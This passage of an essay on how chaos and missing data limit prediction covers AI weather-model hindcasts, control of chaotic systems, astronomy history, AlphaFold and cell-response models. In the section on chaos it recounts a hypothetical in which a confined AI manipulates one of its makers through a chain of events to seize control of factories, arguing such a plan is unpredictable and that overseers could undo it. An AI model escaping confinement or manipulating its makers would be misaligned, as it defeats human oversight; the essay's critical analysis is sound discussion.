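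They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. Fitting 14 days of weather reduced the average squared error at day ten by 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times they fitted 32 days, using more decimal places in the arithmetic. For these, the correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and some statistically detectable skill remained until day 33.

No forecaster could have made these predictions in advance, because the starting states depended on the weather that followed. Pinball shows how much later observations can reveal about a starting state. Suppose someone films the ball for 12 bounces with a camera accurate to one centimetre. Launches that differed by more than about 0.04 nanometres would have ended more than a centimetre apart, so the film determines the launch position to within less than the width of an atom. A player launching the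 ball doesn't have the film. The hindcasts therefore show that some starting states give a month of forecast skill, but not how to find one in time.

A perfect model would always have such a state, the true one. The result is surprising because GraphCast is far from perfect. The version in the study divides the world into cells about 110 km wide at the equator, so it can't represent a thunderstorm. If thunderstorms disrupt large weather systems within two weeks, no starting state should keep GraphCast on course for a month. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather.

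The fitted states might also be compensating for GraphCast's own mistakes. To test this, Vonich and Hakim started a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, from the same states. The states reduced the error in four-day forecasts by 21% in Pangu-Weather, compared with 62% in GraphCast. This suggests that much of the correction was specific to GraphCast, although Pangu-Weather could use only part of each fitted state. The average correction made physical sense because it strengthened a tropical air circulation that the records probably underestimate. But adding that average to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all the improvement came from corrections that differed from case to case.

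Even if GraphCast models error growth correctly, finding these states in time would be very hard. Small differences between two GraphCast forecasts double in about a day. At that rate, extending useful skill from 10 days to 27.5 days would require a starting state about 185,000 (2^17.5) times as accurate.

### AI models without the butterfly effect

AI weather models now beat the best physics-based models on many measures, with far less computation per forecast. They are chaotic but lack the butterfly effect, in which smaller differences between states grow faster. When researchers start the models from almost identical states, the differences grow at a steady rate.

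*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces both the accuracy and the missing butterfly effect to the training data. The records leave out small features and rapid changes, so a model learns how these details affect large weather systems on average, but not how quickly errors in these details grow.

They tested this explanation on a set of equations with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather systems, and 256 fast ones, which stand for small-scale processes. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks of the same design given every variable at every time step behaved much more like the true equations. Tiny errors grew rapidly in these networks, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

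Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. It consists of four networks, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Used alone, the 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one-hour network for only 2.0, but the one-hour network came closer to showing a butterfly effect. The one-hour network's forecasts may also be poor because it has to run 24 times to predict a single day, which gives its errors more chances to build up. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, had already found with a much simpler network that one large step gave better forecasts than many small ones. The experiment with fast and slow variables is stronger evidence of the trade-off, because the researchers could change which variables the networks were given while keeping the time step fixed.

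Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained models to run backwards. Their model gave useful "backcasts" for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. This is surprising, because friction and mixing erase differences in the atmosphere, and a calculation that tries to restore them magnifies every small error. With the simpler equations, the ability disappeared as the training data became more complete.

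These findings weaken the 33-day result as evidence about the atmosphere. GraphCast also learned from records with large grid cells and six-hour gaps, so small-scale errors probably grow more slowly in it than in the atmosphere. A starting state that keeps a GraphCast forecast accurate for a month might do so only because GraphCast doesn't simulate thunderstorms, which would make the errors grow faster.

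They don't refute the result, because the hindcasts matched real weather, which did have thunderstorms. Either those storms had little effect on the large systems, as Vonich and Hakim suspect, or the fitting, which used the later weather, made up for them. Running the fitted states in a physics-based model with realistic storms would help decide between these explanations. Until someone does this, or finds such states without using the later weather, 33 days is not a good estimate of how far ahead anyone could forecast.

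### Does chaos limit every intelligence?

In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) generalize from cases like these. They consider a reasoner that has unlimited computing power and memory but must obey the laws of physics. To do well at many tasks, it must predict the results of each of its possible actions. If a task involves a chaotic system, the reasoner can't predict beyond the horizon, and this limits its skill no matter how intelligent it is.

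AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses three games to show when greater intelligence helps. In noughts and crosses, people already play perfectly, so greater intelligence wouldn't improve their play. In chess, computers have become much better than the best humans. In pinball, neither a person nor a machine can plan more than a few bounces ahead.

The same page applies the argument to a story people sometimes tell about advanced AI. In the story, a confined AI says something to one of its makers that slightly changes the tone of voice he uses with the next person he meets. This starts a long chain of events that ends with the AI in control of factories. The AI could not have planned this, because the chain would pass through chaotic systems it could not predict.

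Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted, and Heninger and Johnson don't claim otherwise. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but the average for July is easy to estimate. A better reasoner may find patterns that others have missed. Some chaotic systems are harder to predict because their averages also change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson suspect that the human brain is partly like this, which would make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but whether this makes a person's decisions unpredictable is unknown.

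The argument is sound for forecasts. In the terms of the insurance investigator's case, the argument is that R can be well below F and that thinking can't close the gap. But R is the value of the best *act*, and an agent often has better options than relying entirely on one long forecast.

### Choosing predictable routes

In Heninger's own account of professional pinball, good players control the ball without trying to predict a long series of bounces. They catch it on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well, and let the ramp return it to the flippers. They repeat this for as long as they can, which keeps the ball away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic.

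A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay makes the same point about advice from a very capable AI. Its user would ask for a plan that works without predicting the unpredictable. A builder who doesn't know which day it will rain next month can put the roof on first. A capable planner may be better at finding such plans, so the limits on forecasting don't limit its results to the same degree. This argument fails when every possible plan depends on a chaotic outcome, such as the weather for an outdoor wedding that must be held on a fixed date next year.

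### Adjusting along the way

An agent that can revise its decisions needs less foresight. In *Prediction*, Millner and Heyen (2021) study how far short-range forecasts can replace long-range ones. In their model, a decision-maker chooses a number X in each period and loses more the further X is from the best value for that period. X might be the amount of electricity a power company plans to generate to meet changing demand. The decision-maker also loses something by changing X, and loses more from one large change than from several small ones that add up to it.

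If changes cost nothing, the company can simply match its output to the latest short-range forecast, and long-range forecasts are worthless to it. If changes are costly, it should start to adjust early. In the 2018 draft of the paper, Millner and Heyen show that the best new value of X is a weighted average of the old value and the expected best values for the current period and all later ones. The weight on the period t steps ahead is

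bₜ = (a/α)(aβ)ᵗ,

where α measures the cost of changes, β is the weight the company gives to the next period's losses relative to this period's, and a is the weight on the old value, which depends on α and β.

With α = 1 and β = 0.95, the company should put 39% of the weight on its old output, 39% on expected demand in the current period, 14% on the next period and 5% on the one after. When α is 3, which Millner and Heyen consider fairly large, the weights fall more slowly, but the period ten steps ahead still gets only about one four-hundredth of the current period's weight. The value of a forecast also depends on how uncertain the company would be without it, and the distant future is usually more uncertain. Allowing for this, they find that short-range accuracy can still matter much more than long-range accuracy, even when changes are expensive.

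Some decisions can't be adjusted later. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a summary from the American Economic Association, points out that a farmer who has planted wheat can't switch to rice when the forecast changes. The model also assumes that the decision-maker can't affect the outside world. The power company, for example, follows demand but doesn't influence it. The model therefore supports correcting course in response to a chaotic system, but it doesn't show whether an agent could control one.

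### Controlling a chaotic system

Another commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay describes chaotic systems as "steerable". If tiny differences have large effects, an agent that chooses the tiny differences can produce large effects with little effort.

Suppose the pinball player can measure the ball's path to within 0.1 mm before each bounce and correct it by nudging the table. Without nudges, she could predict only about three bounces. If she makes a perfect nudge before every bounce, the error still grows from 0.1 mm to 0.5 mm during the bounce, but she then measures again and removes most of it with the next nudge. She can repeat this indefinitely. To plan 100 bounces in advance without nudging, she would need to know the starting position to within about 3 × 10⁻⁷² metres.

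She still needs information, but she can collect it as she goes. Each bounce multiplies the range of possible positions by five, so she needs at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of new information per bounce to keep the range from growing.

In 1990 Ditto, Rauseo and Spano tried this on a real chaotic system and reported the results in *Experimental Control of Chaos*. They clamped a thin metal ribbon upright at its base. The ribbon became stiffer or softer as the magnetic field around it changed, so an oscillating field made it bend and straighten. At some settings it swayed chaotically.

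They used a method that Ott, Grebogi and Yorke had published the same year. A chaotic system has many repeating motions that it never settles into, because any small disturbance drives it away from them. The experimenters chose one in which the ribbon would return to the same position, x*, once per cycle. From recordings of its movement, they estimated how fast it would drift away from x* and how a small change in the field would shift it. They didn't need the equations of motion. In simplified form, the position in the next cycle is given by

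xₙ₊₁ − x* = μ(xₙ − x*) + g pₙ,

where xₙ is the position in cycle n, μ is the factor by which the drift grows in each cycle, pₙ is the change in the field and g is the effect of that change. Setting pₙ = −μ(xₙ − x*)/g cancels the drift.

The experimenters waited until the ribbon came close to x*, then began correcting the field once per cycle. The ribbon settled into the repeating motion. They could also make it repeat every two cycles. When they stopped the corrections, it became chaotic again.

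The ribbon experiment supports the claim that control can replace long-range prediction, since the experimenters never had to predict more than one cycle ahead. It also confirms a warning, made in the discussion of the essay, that control of a chaotic system lasts only as long as the controller keeps intervening. The experimenters could choose only among motions the ribbon already had.

Steering can also take a system somewhere new. In the early 1980s, NASA's ISEE-3 spacecraft was near a point between the Earth and the Sun where small pushes have large effects on a spacecraft's later path. Engineers used a little fuel and several passes by the Moon to redirect it to a comet, which it reached in 1985. They could do this because they knew its position and the laws of its motion very accurately, and could correct its course along the way.

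The atmosphere is much harder to control than a ribbon or a spacecraft. AI Impacts describes weather as partly controllable, for example by seeding clouds, but notes that anyone trying to control it would have to adjust their actions daily as new errors grew. The ribbon's experimenters had one drift to cancel and could measure it in every cycle. In the atmosphere, errors grow in thousands of storms at once, fastest in the smallest storms, and a controller would have to detect and correct them within hours over much of the globe. For now, people mostly adjust their plans to the weather.

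Other agents can also make control harder. One commenter points out that people watching a system can undo a small push before its effects build up, even if they are much less intelligent than whoever made the push. The AI in the story about the tone of voice would have faced both problems, because it could not see how the chain of events was developing or step in when it went wrong. An AI that talked to the same person every day could see how things were going and step in, and would need to predict only the next reply.

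## Neptune, Mercury and the falling apple: how much theory existing data can yield

Weather forecasters know the laws that govern air but not its exact starting state. Scientists looking for a new law may have good records of what happened but must work out why. A better reasoner might find the law from the same records, or it might also have to wait for new measurements. Astronomy has well-known examples of both.

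### Neptune and Vulcan

By the mid-1840s the planet Uranus was about two arcminutes (a thirtieth of a degree) away from the position calculated from Newton's law of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier, a French astronomer, assumed that an unseen planet was pulling it off course and calculated that planet's position. His letter with the prediction reached the Berlin observatory on 23 September 1846, and that night Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place. Planets stay close to a single line across the sky, and without the calculation Galle would have had to search about 180 times as much of that line.

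The records of Uranus's motion only partly determined Neptune's orbit and mass. Le Verrier put Neptune's average distance from the Sun at about 36 times the Earth's, when it is 30, and estimated its mass at about twice the true value. He could still predict its direction correctly, because a heavy planet further away pulls on Uranus much as a lighter, nearer one does.

Astronomers might have found Neptune much earlier if they had analysed their existing data better. Observers at Jérôme Lalande's observatory in Paris recorded it as a star on two nights in May 1795. The two positions disagreed, and the observers took this for an error. After Neptune was discovered in 1846, astronomers recognised it in the old entries and used them to correct their calculations of its orbit.

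In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and the pull of the other planets explains about 530 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Le Verrier found another 38 arcseconds per century that it didn't explain, a figure Simon Newcomb later corrected to 43. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor then told him about seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and in 1860 Le Verrier announced a new planet, soon known as Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it doesn't exist.

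The reasoning that had found Neptune failed here because Mercury's motion fitted more than one explanation. In 1894 Asaph Hall showed that a tiny change in Newton's law would also work. If gravity weakens with distance as 1/r^(2+δ) instead of 1/r², the closest point of an orbit advances by about πδ radians per revolution. Mercury makes 415 revolutions a century, so with δ = 0.00000016 the advance is

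415 × π × 0.00000016 ≈ 0.00021 radians, or 43 arcseconds.

The same law would move the closest point of the Moon's orbit by an extra 137 arcseconds a century. About ten years later, Ernest Brown had calculated the Moon's motion accurately enough to rule this out. Astronomers had been recording the Moon's position for centuries, so in this case better calculation eliminated a theory.

Albert Einstein explained Mercury's motion in November 1915 with general relativity, in which mass and energy curve space and time. The theory adds an advance per revolution of

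6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius and e a measure of how far the orbit is from a circle. For Mercury this comes to 43 arcseconds a century, with no number left to adjust.

Mercury's anomaly had been in the records for 56 years when general relativity explained it. Part of the delay was due to unfinished thinking, since Einstein started in 1907 from the long-known fact that all bodies fall at the same rate. But he also built on special relativity, his 1905 theory, which grew out of work on electricity and light that was mostly done after 1859. A perfect reasoner with only the records of 1859 might have thought of general relativity, but would have had less reason to believe it.

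Einstein knew about Mercury while he was working on the theory, so a sceptic could suspect that he had shaped the theory to fit. The solar eclipse of 1919 provided a test whose result nobody knew in advance. General relativity predicted that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the value calculated from Newton's theory. British astronomers measured 1.98 arcseconds in Brazil and 1.61 on the island of Príncipe. A third telescope gave about 0.9, close to the Newtonian value, but they set that result aside because the images were blurred.

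### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, thinks a much better reasoner could have thought of general relativity with far less evidence than Einstein had. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), he imagines a superintelligence watching the world through a webcam. By the third frame of a falling apple, he writes, it would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". A single frame might be enough if it also showed a bent blade of grass.

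In the story, stars flicker to send pictures from another universe to an Earth where Einsteins are common. The first picture contains about four million bits and takes a month and a half to arrive. After years of analysis, two theories remain. One treats the picture as a view of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other as a cellular automaton. Ten years after the first picture, a second begins to arrive. Its first 128 bits, which take about two minutes to arrive, rule out the leading automaton theories.

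So even in Yudkowsky's story, a new observation quickly settles a question that a planet of geniuses could not settle by thinking. His main point is that they learned a great deal from a few pictures and were still far from the theoretical limit. He describes that limit with *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method that assigns a starting probability to every hypothesis a computer could run, with simpler ones getting more, and updates these probabilities on the data. On average, each new bit eliminates at most half of the remaining probability.

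If a theory takes 8,000 bits to write down, its starting probability is roughly one in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, and about 8,000 perfectly informative bits could make it a leading candidate. A single webcam frame can contain millions of bits, so by this measure a webcam seems to provide plenty of evidence.

But most of those bits may reveal nothing about gravity, as a computational physicist who blogs as titotal objected in a 2023 reply. A 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on contains a lot of data but almost no information about the room. Successive frames of a falling apple also repeat each other, so the twenty-first adds little to the first twenty.

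titotal accepts that a superintelligence could learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre move further across the image than points near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. Three frames give three heights, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the difference y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁ reveals the apple's acceleration. It would take a fourth frame to check that the acceleration is constant.

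The next step, from acceleration to a law of gravity, is much harder. Under Newton's law, all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other. If each weighs 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds it would move each apple about a nanometre, roughly the width of ten atoms. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, because of an error in dividing the force by the mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times the force of that attraction. To measure the attraction between objects in 1798, Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and a closed case to keep out draughts.

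Other explanations fit the video just as well. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To reach Newton's explanation, the superintelligence would have to suppose that an object out of view is about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. Even then it couldn't tell how gravity depends on distance, because over a one-metre fall the Earth's pull grows by about three parts in ten million under an inverse-square law and about five under an inverse-cube law.

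titotal illustrates the article with pictures of an apple and some grass, and reveals at the end that both are computer-generated. The software that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. If a real apple and a simulated one can produce the same frames, no reasoner can tell from the frames alone which laws produced them.

### How small is the difference?

The difference between Newton's theory and Einstein's can be estimated for the apple itself. When an object falls a height h under gravity g, the relativistic correction to its motion, as a fraction of the distance fallen, is roughly

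gh/c² = (9.8 × 1) / (3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 10⁻¹⁶

for a fall of one metre. The apple's position would therefore differ by about 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than a tenth of the width of a proton. Relativity also makes a larger correction because of the Earth's whole gravitational field, but this only changes the value of g slightly, and the viewer has to estimate g from the video anyway.

Suppose a very good camera can locate the apple to within a hundredth of a millimetre. The correction is about a hundred billion times smaller. Averaging n independent measurements reduces the error by a factor of √n, so the viewer would need about 10²² measurements to detect the correction. At 30 frames a second, that would take around ten trillion years, even without wind.

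A different instrument can detect the effect much sooner. Relativity predicts that a clock raised by a height h runs faster by the same fraction, gh/c². In 2010 physicists in Colorado confirmed this with two extremely precise atomic clocks, one 33 cm higher than the other.

### What a preference for simple theories can do

Yudkowsky's claim requires only that the superintelligence *consider* general relativity. titotal reads him as making the stronger claim that a frame of an apple and a frame of grass would make the theory fairly likely. titotal acknowledges other possible readings, but says that merely writing down the equations isn't deduction, since a monkey at a typewriter could do that.

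Bayes' rule shows what the video can contribute:

P(GR | video) / P(Newton | video) = [P(video | GR) / P(video | Newton)] × [P(GR) / P(Newton)].

Here GR stands for general relativity. Both theories predict the same video to within the camera's precision, so the first ratio on the right is almost exactly 1, and the odds between the theories are the same after the video as before it.

The superintelligence can still rank the two theories by simplicity. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting probability, and general relativity takes 20 bits more than Newton's theory, the odds against general relativity are about a million to one. If it takes fewer bits than Newton's theory, it starts out more probable. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders argue that general relativity might look just as simple to a reasoner who knew the mathematics of curved space thoroughly. titotal doubts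 that it would without other evidence, such as the behaviour of light. Which theory is simpler depends partly on the language used to describe them, so two perfect reasoners could disagree after watching the same video.

Yudkowsky's claim is therefore plausible if it means that a superintelligence would include general relativity in a long list of possible theories. The spaceship explanation even suggests general relativity, because Einstein began with the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same. But the video gives no reason to prefer the theory to Newton's.

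Having general relativity on a list of candidate theories could still be valuable, because astronomers could use it to decide which observations to make. An astronomer who had thought of the theory in 1859 could have calculated Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds per century, skipped the search for Vulcan and started planning to photograph stars during an eclipse.

### How much would greater intelligence help science?

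In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" on his website, The Technium, for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He returned to the idea there in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter would still "know nothing new" without a particle collider. He also argues that intelligence alone could not cure cancer, because that requires experiments on living cells, which take time.

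Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science considerably, partly through simulations that narrow down what to test. But a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and researchers have to compare its results with the real thing to check that the omission doesn't matter.

That check is sometimes easy. A computer can calculate Neptune's position a hundred years from now almost instantly, while ignoring the planet's weather. Kelly's claim about colliders is also too strong. In the late 1990s physicists reanalysed data from JADE, a detector in Hamburg that had shut down in 1986. With better theory and methods, they measured how the strength of the force that binds quarks together changes with energy. They needed the original collider data, but they learned something new from it without running another collision.

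Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), accepts that prediction has real limits, but points out that we can't tell from their existence whether humans are anywhere near them.

He treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as few observations as possible, which actions will best achieve one's goals. Research on human experts suggests that this kind of learning needs reliable cues and quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters and chess players get both, and become very good. Intelligence analysts often face unique situations and never find out whether they were right, so experience helps them much less. An AI doing the analyst's job would also lack this feedback.

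Sotala expects AI to have more of an advantage in combining what it already knows. He cites research suggesting that people can usually keep track of only about three causes and six steps when they imagine how events will unfold. One professor used three economic variables to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to market reforms, but he didn't foresee that the government would be slow to close unproductive factories. An AI could include many more variables and correct its model when a prediction failed. These examples make further improvement plausible, but they don't measure how much better the best possible prediction would be.

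In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei uses the economic idea of *marginal returns* to ask how much each further gain in intelligence would help. An air force with plenty of pilots but few planes gains little from another pilot, and more intelligence may likewise achieve little when something else is scarce. The limits he lists are the slow pace of experiments, missing data, the unpredictability of chaotic systems, human rules and institutions, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, already have many theories but too little data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

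Amodei expects these limits to matter less over time as AI finds ways around them, for instance by designing faster experiments. Even with these limits, he predicts that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He expects intelligence to remove more of the obstacles than Kelly does, but both think it will often have to wait for data.

Some critics think that even Amodei underestimates what greater intelligence could do. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* argues that he doesn't expect very large gains beyond the human level. It admits to having no new argument that such gains are possible, but points to how much people already differ in ability. If brains of similar size and energy use can differ so much, it argues, the human level is unlikely to be close to the limit. This is a reasonable argument that better thinking is possible, but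 it doesn't show how much remains to be found in existing data.

Other critics argue that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, so in principle a reasoner with enough computing power could work out their consequences, and many experiments merely save computation. Some do only that, as the device's answers did in the attack on RSA. But the laws don't specify which particular things exist. A reasoner who knew all of physics but had never heard of a dog couldn't deduce that there are dogs on Earth, let alone how a dog's liver handles a new drug. Even with unlimited computation, the reasoner could work this out only if existing records also determined the relevant facts about dogs.

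The critics' best reply is that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments than humans do, and different ones, and nobody has measured how many fewer. One way to start would be to train an AI model only on documents from before 1915 and see whether it proposed general relativity. Success would show that a reasoner could arrive at the theory from the evidence of the time, though the model would still need observations of an eclipse to test how starlight bends.

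## Protein structures and cell responses: when a simulator or a database replaces the laboratory

A *protein* is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but measuring the shape can take months or years of laboratory work and sometimes fails.

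In principle they could calculate the shape instead, because physicists know the laws that govern atoms. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* gives three reasons why this proved hard. Simulating the atoms takes too much computation even for a protein of moderate size, models of the forces between atoms are not accurate enough, and a protein's stability depends on its surroundings. A reasoner with unlimited computation could simulate every atom and calculate the forces from quantum mechanics, but it would still need information about the surroundings, which the amino acid sequence doesn't contain.

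### How AlphaFold used two databases

By 2020 biologists had two large bodies of evidence about protein shapes. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971, held about 170,000 measured structures, and other databases held hundreds of millions of protein sequences from many kinds of organisms. The measured structures covered only a small share of proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* notes that only 35% of human proteins had an entry in the archive, and many entries showed just a fragment of the protein.

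The sequences contain information about shape because a protein usually keeps its shape as it evolves, even when many of its amino acids change. *Starting at Go* explains that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together. Suppose the 12th and 80th amino acids touch and are held together by opposite electric charges. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may fall apart unless another mutation reverses the other. Half the related species might then have a positive charge at position 12 and a negative one at 80, and the other half the reverse. Knowing the charge at one position would then give a full bit of information about the other, whereas it would give none if the positions had evolved independently.

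A researcher who finds many pairs of positions that change together knows which parts of the protein chain lie close to each other, and this rules out most shapes. But two positions that never touch may also change together, because both touch a third. Researchers needed better statistics and, eventually, neural networks to separate direct contacts from indirect ones.

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, starts from a protein's sequence, the sequences of related proteins and any similar structures in the archive. Its network repeatedly updates two tables, one of the aligned sequences and one with an entry for every pair of positions, and then places the atoms in space. The network learned to do this from the measured structures.

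Researchers test such programs in a competition called CASP. As *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* describes, the organisers send out sequences of proteins whose structures are new and still unpublished, and each group has three weeks to predict them. The main score is

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the share of amino acids within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, P₂ the share within two, and so on. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold2 averaged 0.88 on 96 targets, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the width of a carbon atom.

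Earlier programs had access to much the same databases and did far worse, so method and computation limited their predictions more than information did. The databases mostly saved researchers computation, because an unlimited reasoner could have worked out most of the answers in them without looking, as it could the informant's names in the planted clique problem.

Structure prediction is now a routine tool. DeepMind's public database contains more than 200 million predicted structures, and AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Predictions remain less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, for regions without a fixed shape, and for proteins that switch between several shapes. Biologists still use laboratory experiments for these cases and whenever a small error in an atom's position would matter.

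### Switching genes on and off

Biologists also want to predict how a cell responds when they switch a gene on or off. They measure the response by counting RNA molecules, the working copies that a cell makes of its active genes. Nobody could test every combination, because humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million possible pairs of genes, and the response can differ between types of cell.

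Several groups have therefore trained *foundation models* on RNA counts from millions of cells. Foundation models are large neural networks that learn from general data before someone adapts them to a particular task. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five of these models and two other deep-learning models.

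In the first test, they used data from leukaemia cells in which other researchers had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models learned from all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the activity of other genes for the remaining 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random splits of the pairs. For comparison, they simply added the effects of the two genes:

predicted activity = (activity with A) + (activity with B) − (normal activity),

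with activity on a logarithmic scale. If a gene's activity is normally 5, rises to 7 when A is on and to 6 when B is on, the prediction for both together is 7 + 6 − 5 = 8. This sum uses no data from pairs at all, yet every model had a substantially larger error.

The sum fails when two genes interact, so a better model should have an advantage in those cases. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions in 124,000 possible cases, about 4%. None of the models identified them better than a baseline that always predicted normal activity. That baseline does better than one might expect because the combined effect in most interactions is smaller than the sum.

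The models also had to predict the effects of switching on or off genes that had not been switched in the training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a baseline that always predicted the average response to switching the other genes.

The researchers then gave the linear model different kinds of background knowledge. Information that two foundation models had learned from millions of ordinary cells helped only a little. Results from switching genes off in a different cell line helped much more, and with them the linear model consistently beat every other method.

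Data from ordinary cells may not be enough to show which genes control which. Suppose genes A and B are always active together. A might switch on B, B might switch on A, or a third gene might switch on both. All three possibilities produce the same data in undisturbed cells, so a reasoner that has seen only those cells can't tell them apart, however long it thinks. Real records contain more clues, such as the order in which genes become active as a cell matures, but switching off A directly tests whether it switches on B, because B turns off only if it does.

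The study covered only four datasets, although the researchers asked the models' developers to check their code. Other groups have found much the same. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning models, and *Systema* finds that plain averages did about as well as established methods on ten datasets. Some newer tests favour foundation models on particular measures, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out".

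### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation in California, holds an annual competition in which teams predict the results of experiments it has not yet published. For the first one, it measured about 300,000 human stem cells after reducing the activity of 300 genes. Teams received some of the results and predicted the rest.

According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, almost all the models were worse than the baseline at predicting the activity of individual genes. They improved more at identifying which genes had changed and at distinguishing the effects of different experiments, though teams could raise their score on this last task by exaggerating every effect. The winning teams combined neural networks with ordinary statistics.

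The 2026 task was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams had to predict responses in cell types for which they had seen only undisturbed examples, though they could use any other data. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that other researchers had already tested nearly all of the 300 genes in other cells. The leading teams that described their methods took those measured responses and adjusted them for the new cells. Xaira Therapeutics came third with a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but it also used earlier experiments to correct the model's output.

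Arc's analysis of the ten best models in the preliminary round shows the limits of this approach. When researchers reduce the activity of the same gene in different cell lines, the measured responses have a similarity of 0.55. The models' predictions had similarities of 0.77 to 0.89, so they missed much of what makes each type of cell different. They also predicted too many changes. An experiment typically altered the activity of 22 to 44 genes significantly, while the winning model typically predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that the models so far add little to a real measurement from another cell line.

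Google DeepMind's *CellGemma* claims that a new foundation model beat the average response in all 32 of the company's tests. Google used the model to run more than a million simulated experiments, looking for drugs that would make tumour cells easier for immune cells to recognise. Several of the drugs it ranked highly worked on thyroid cancer cells in the laboratory, so a model can be useful for choosing experiments even if it can't replace them. Independent researchers still need to repeat the 32 tests.

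### Data, noise or method?

When the sum of two measurements predicts better than a large neural network, the network's method is at fault, because the same data supported a better prediction. A better method may therefore still get more out of existing data. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second in the 2026 challenge after carefully combining 222 public datasets.

More data of the right kind also seems to help. The sequencing company Illumina won by 0.105 points, while only 0.020 points separated second place from seventh. It credits a new algorithm and its own data from experiments on more than 200 cell lines. The contest can't show how much each contributed, but Illumina has released a version of the algorithm, so someone could find out by running it on FlowState's public data.

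Measurement noise sets another limit. Cellular Intelligence, a company that studies the problem, says that many methods detect fewer than half the RNA molecules in a cell. Suppose a method has a 40% chance of detecting each molecule. A gene with four RNA molecules in each cell will then look inactive in about 13% of cells (0.6⁴), and no later processing can show for certain which cells those are.

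Gowri, Sadalski and colleagues (2025), in *A measurement noise scaling law for cellular representation learning*, trained 1,670 models on data with different amounts of noise. Performance improved with the logarithm of measurement quality. Models of protein sequences still performed well on noisy data but models of single cells did not, which is one reason AlphaFold's success has been hard to repeat.

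Noise matters less for the average response of many cells. In its first challenge, Arc measured about 1,000 cells for each gene, which makes the random error in the average about 32 times smaller than in a single cell. For averages, the shortage of experiments on different cell types is probably the more important limit. Even so, *How did we get a regression model to the top*, by Turbine, a company that entered the challenge, argues that with relevant data some predictions are nearly as accurate as repeating the experiment. A model can't do much better than that, because the remaining differences are due to chance.

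### When a simulator can replace an experiment

A simulator can replace an experiment only if it uses the right laws, has measured values for the quantities it needs, stays accurate for as far ahead as the decision requires, and has been tested against reality in similar cases. When all four conditions hold, as they do for the rules of chess, the only remaining limit is computing power.

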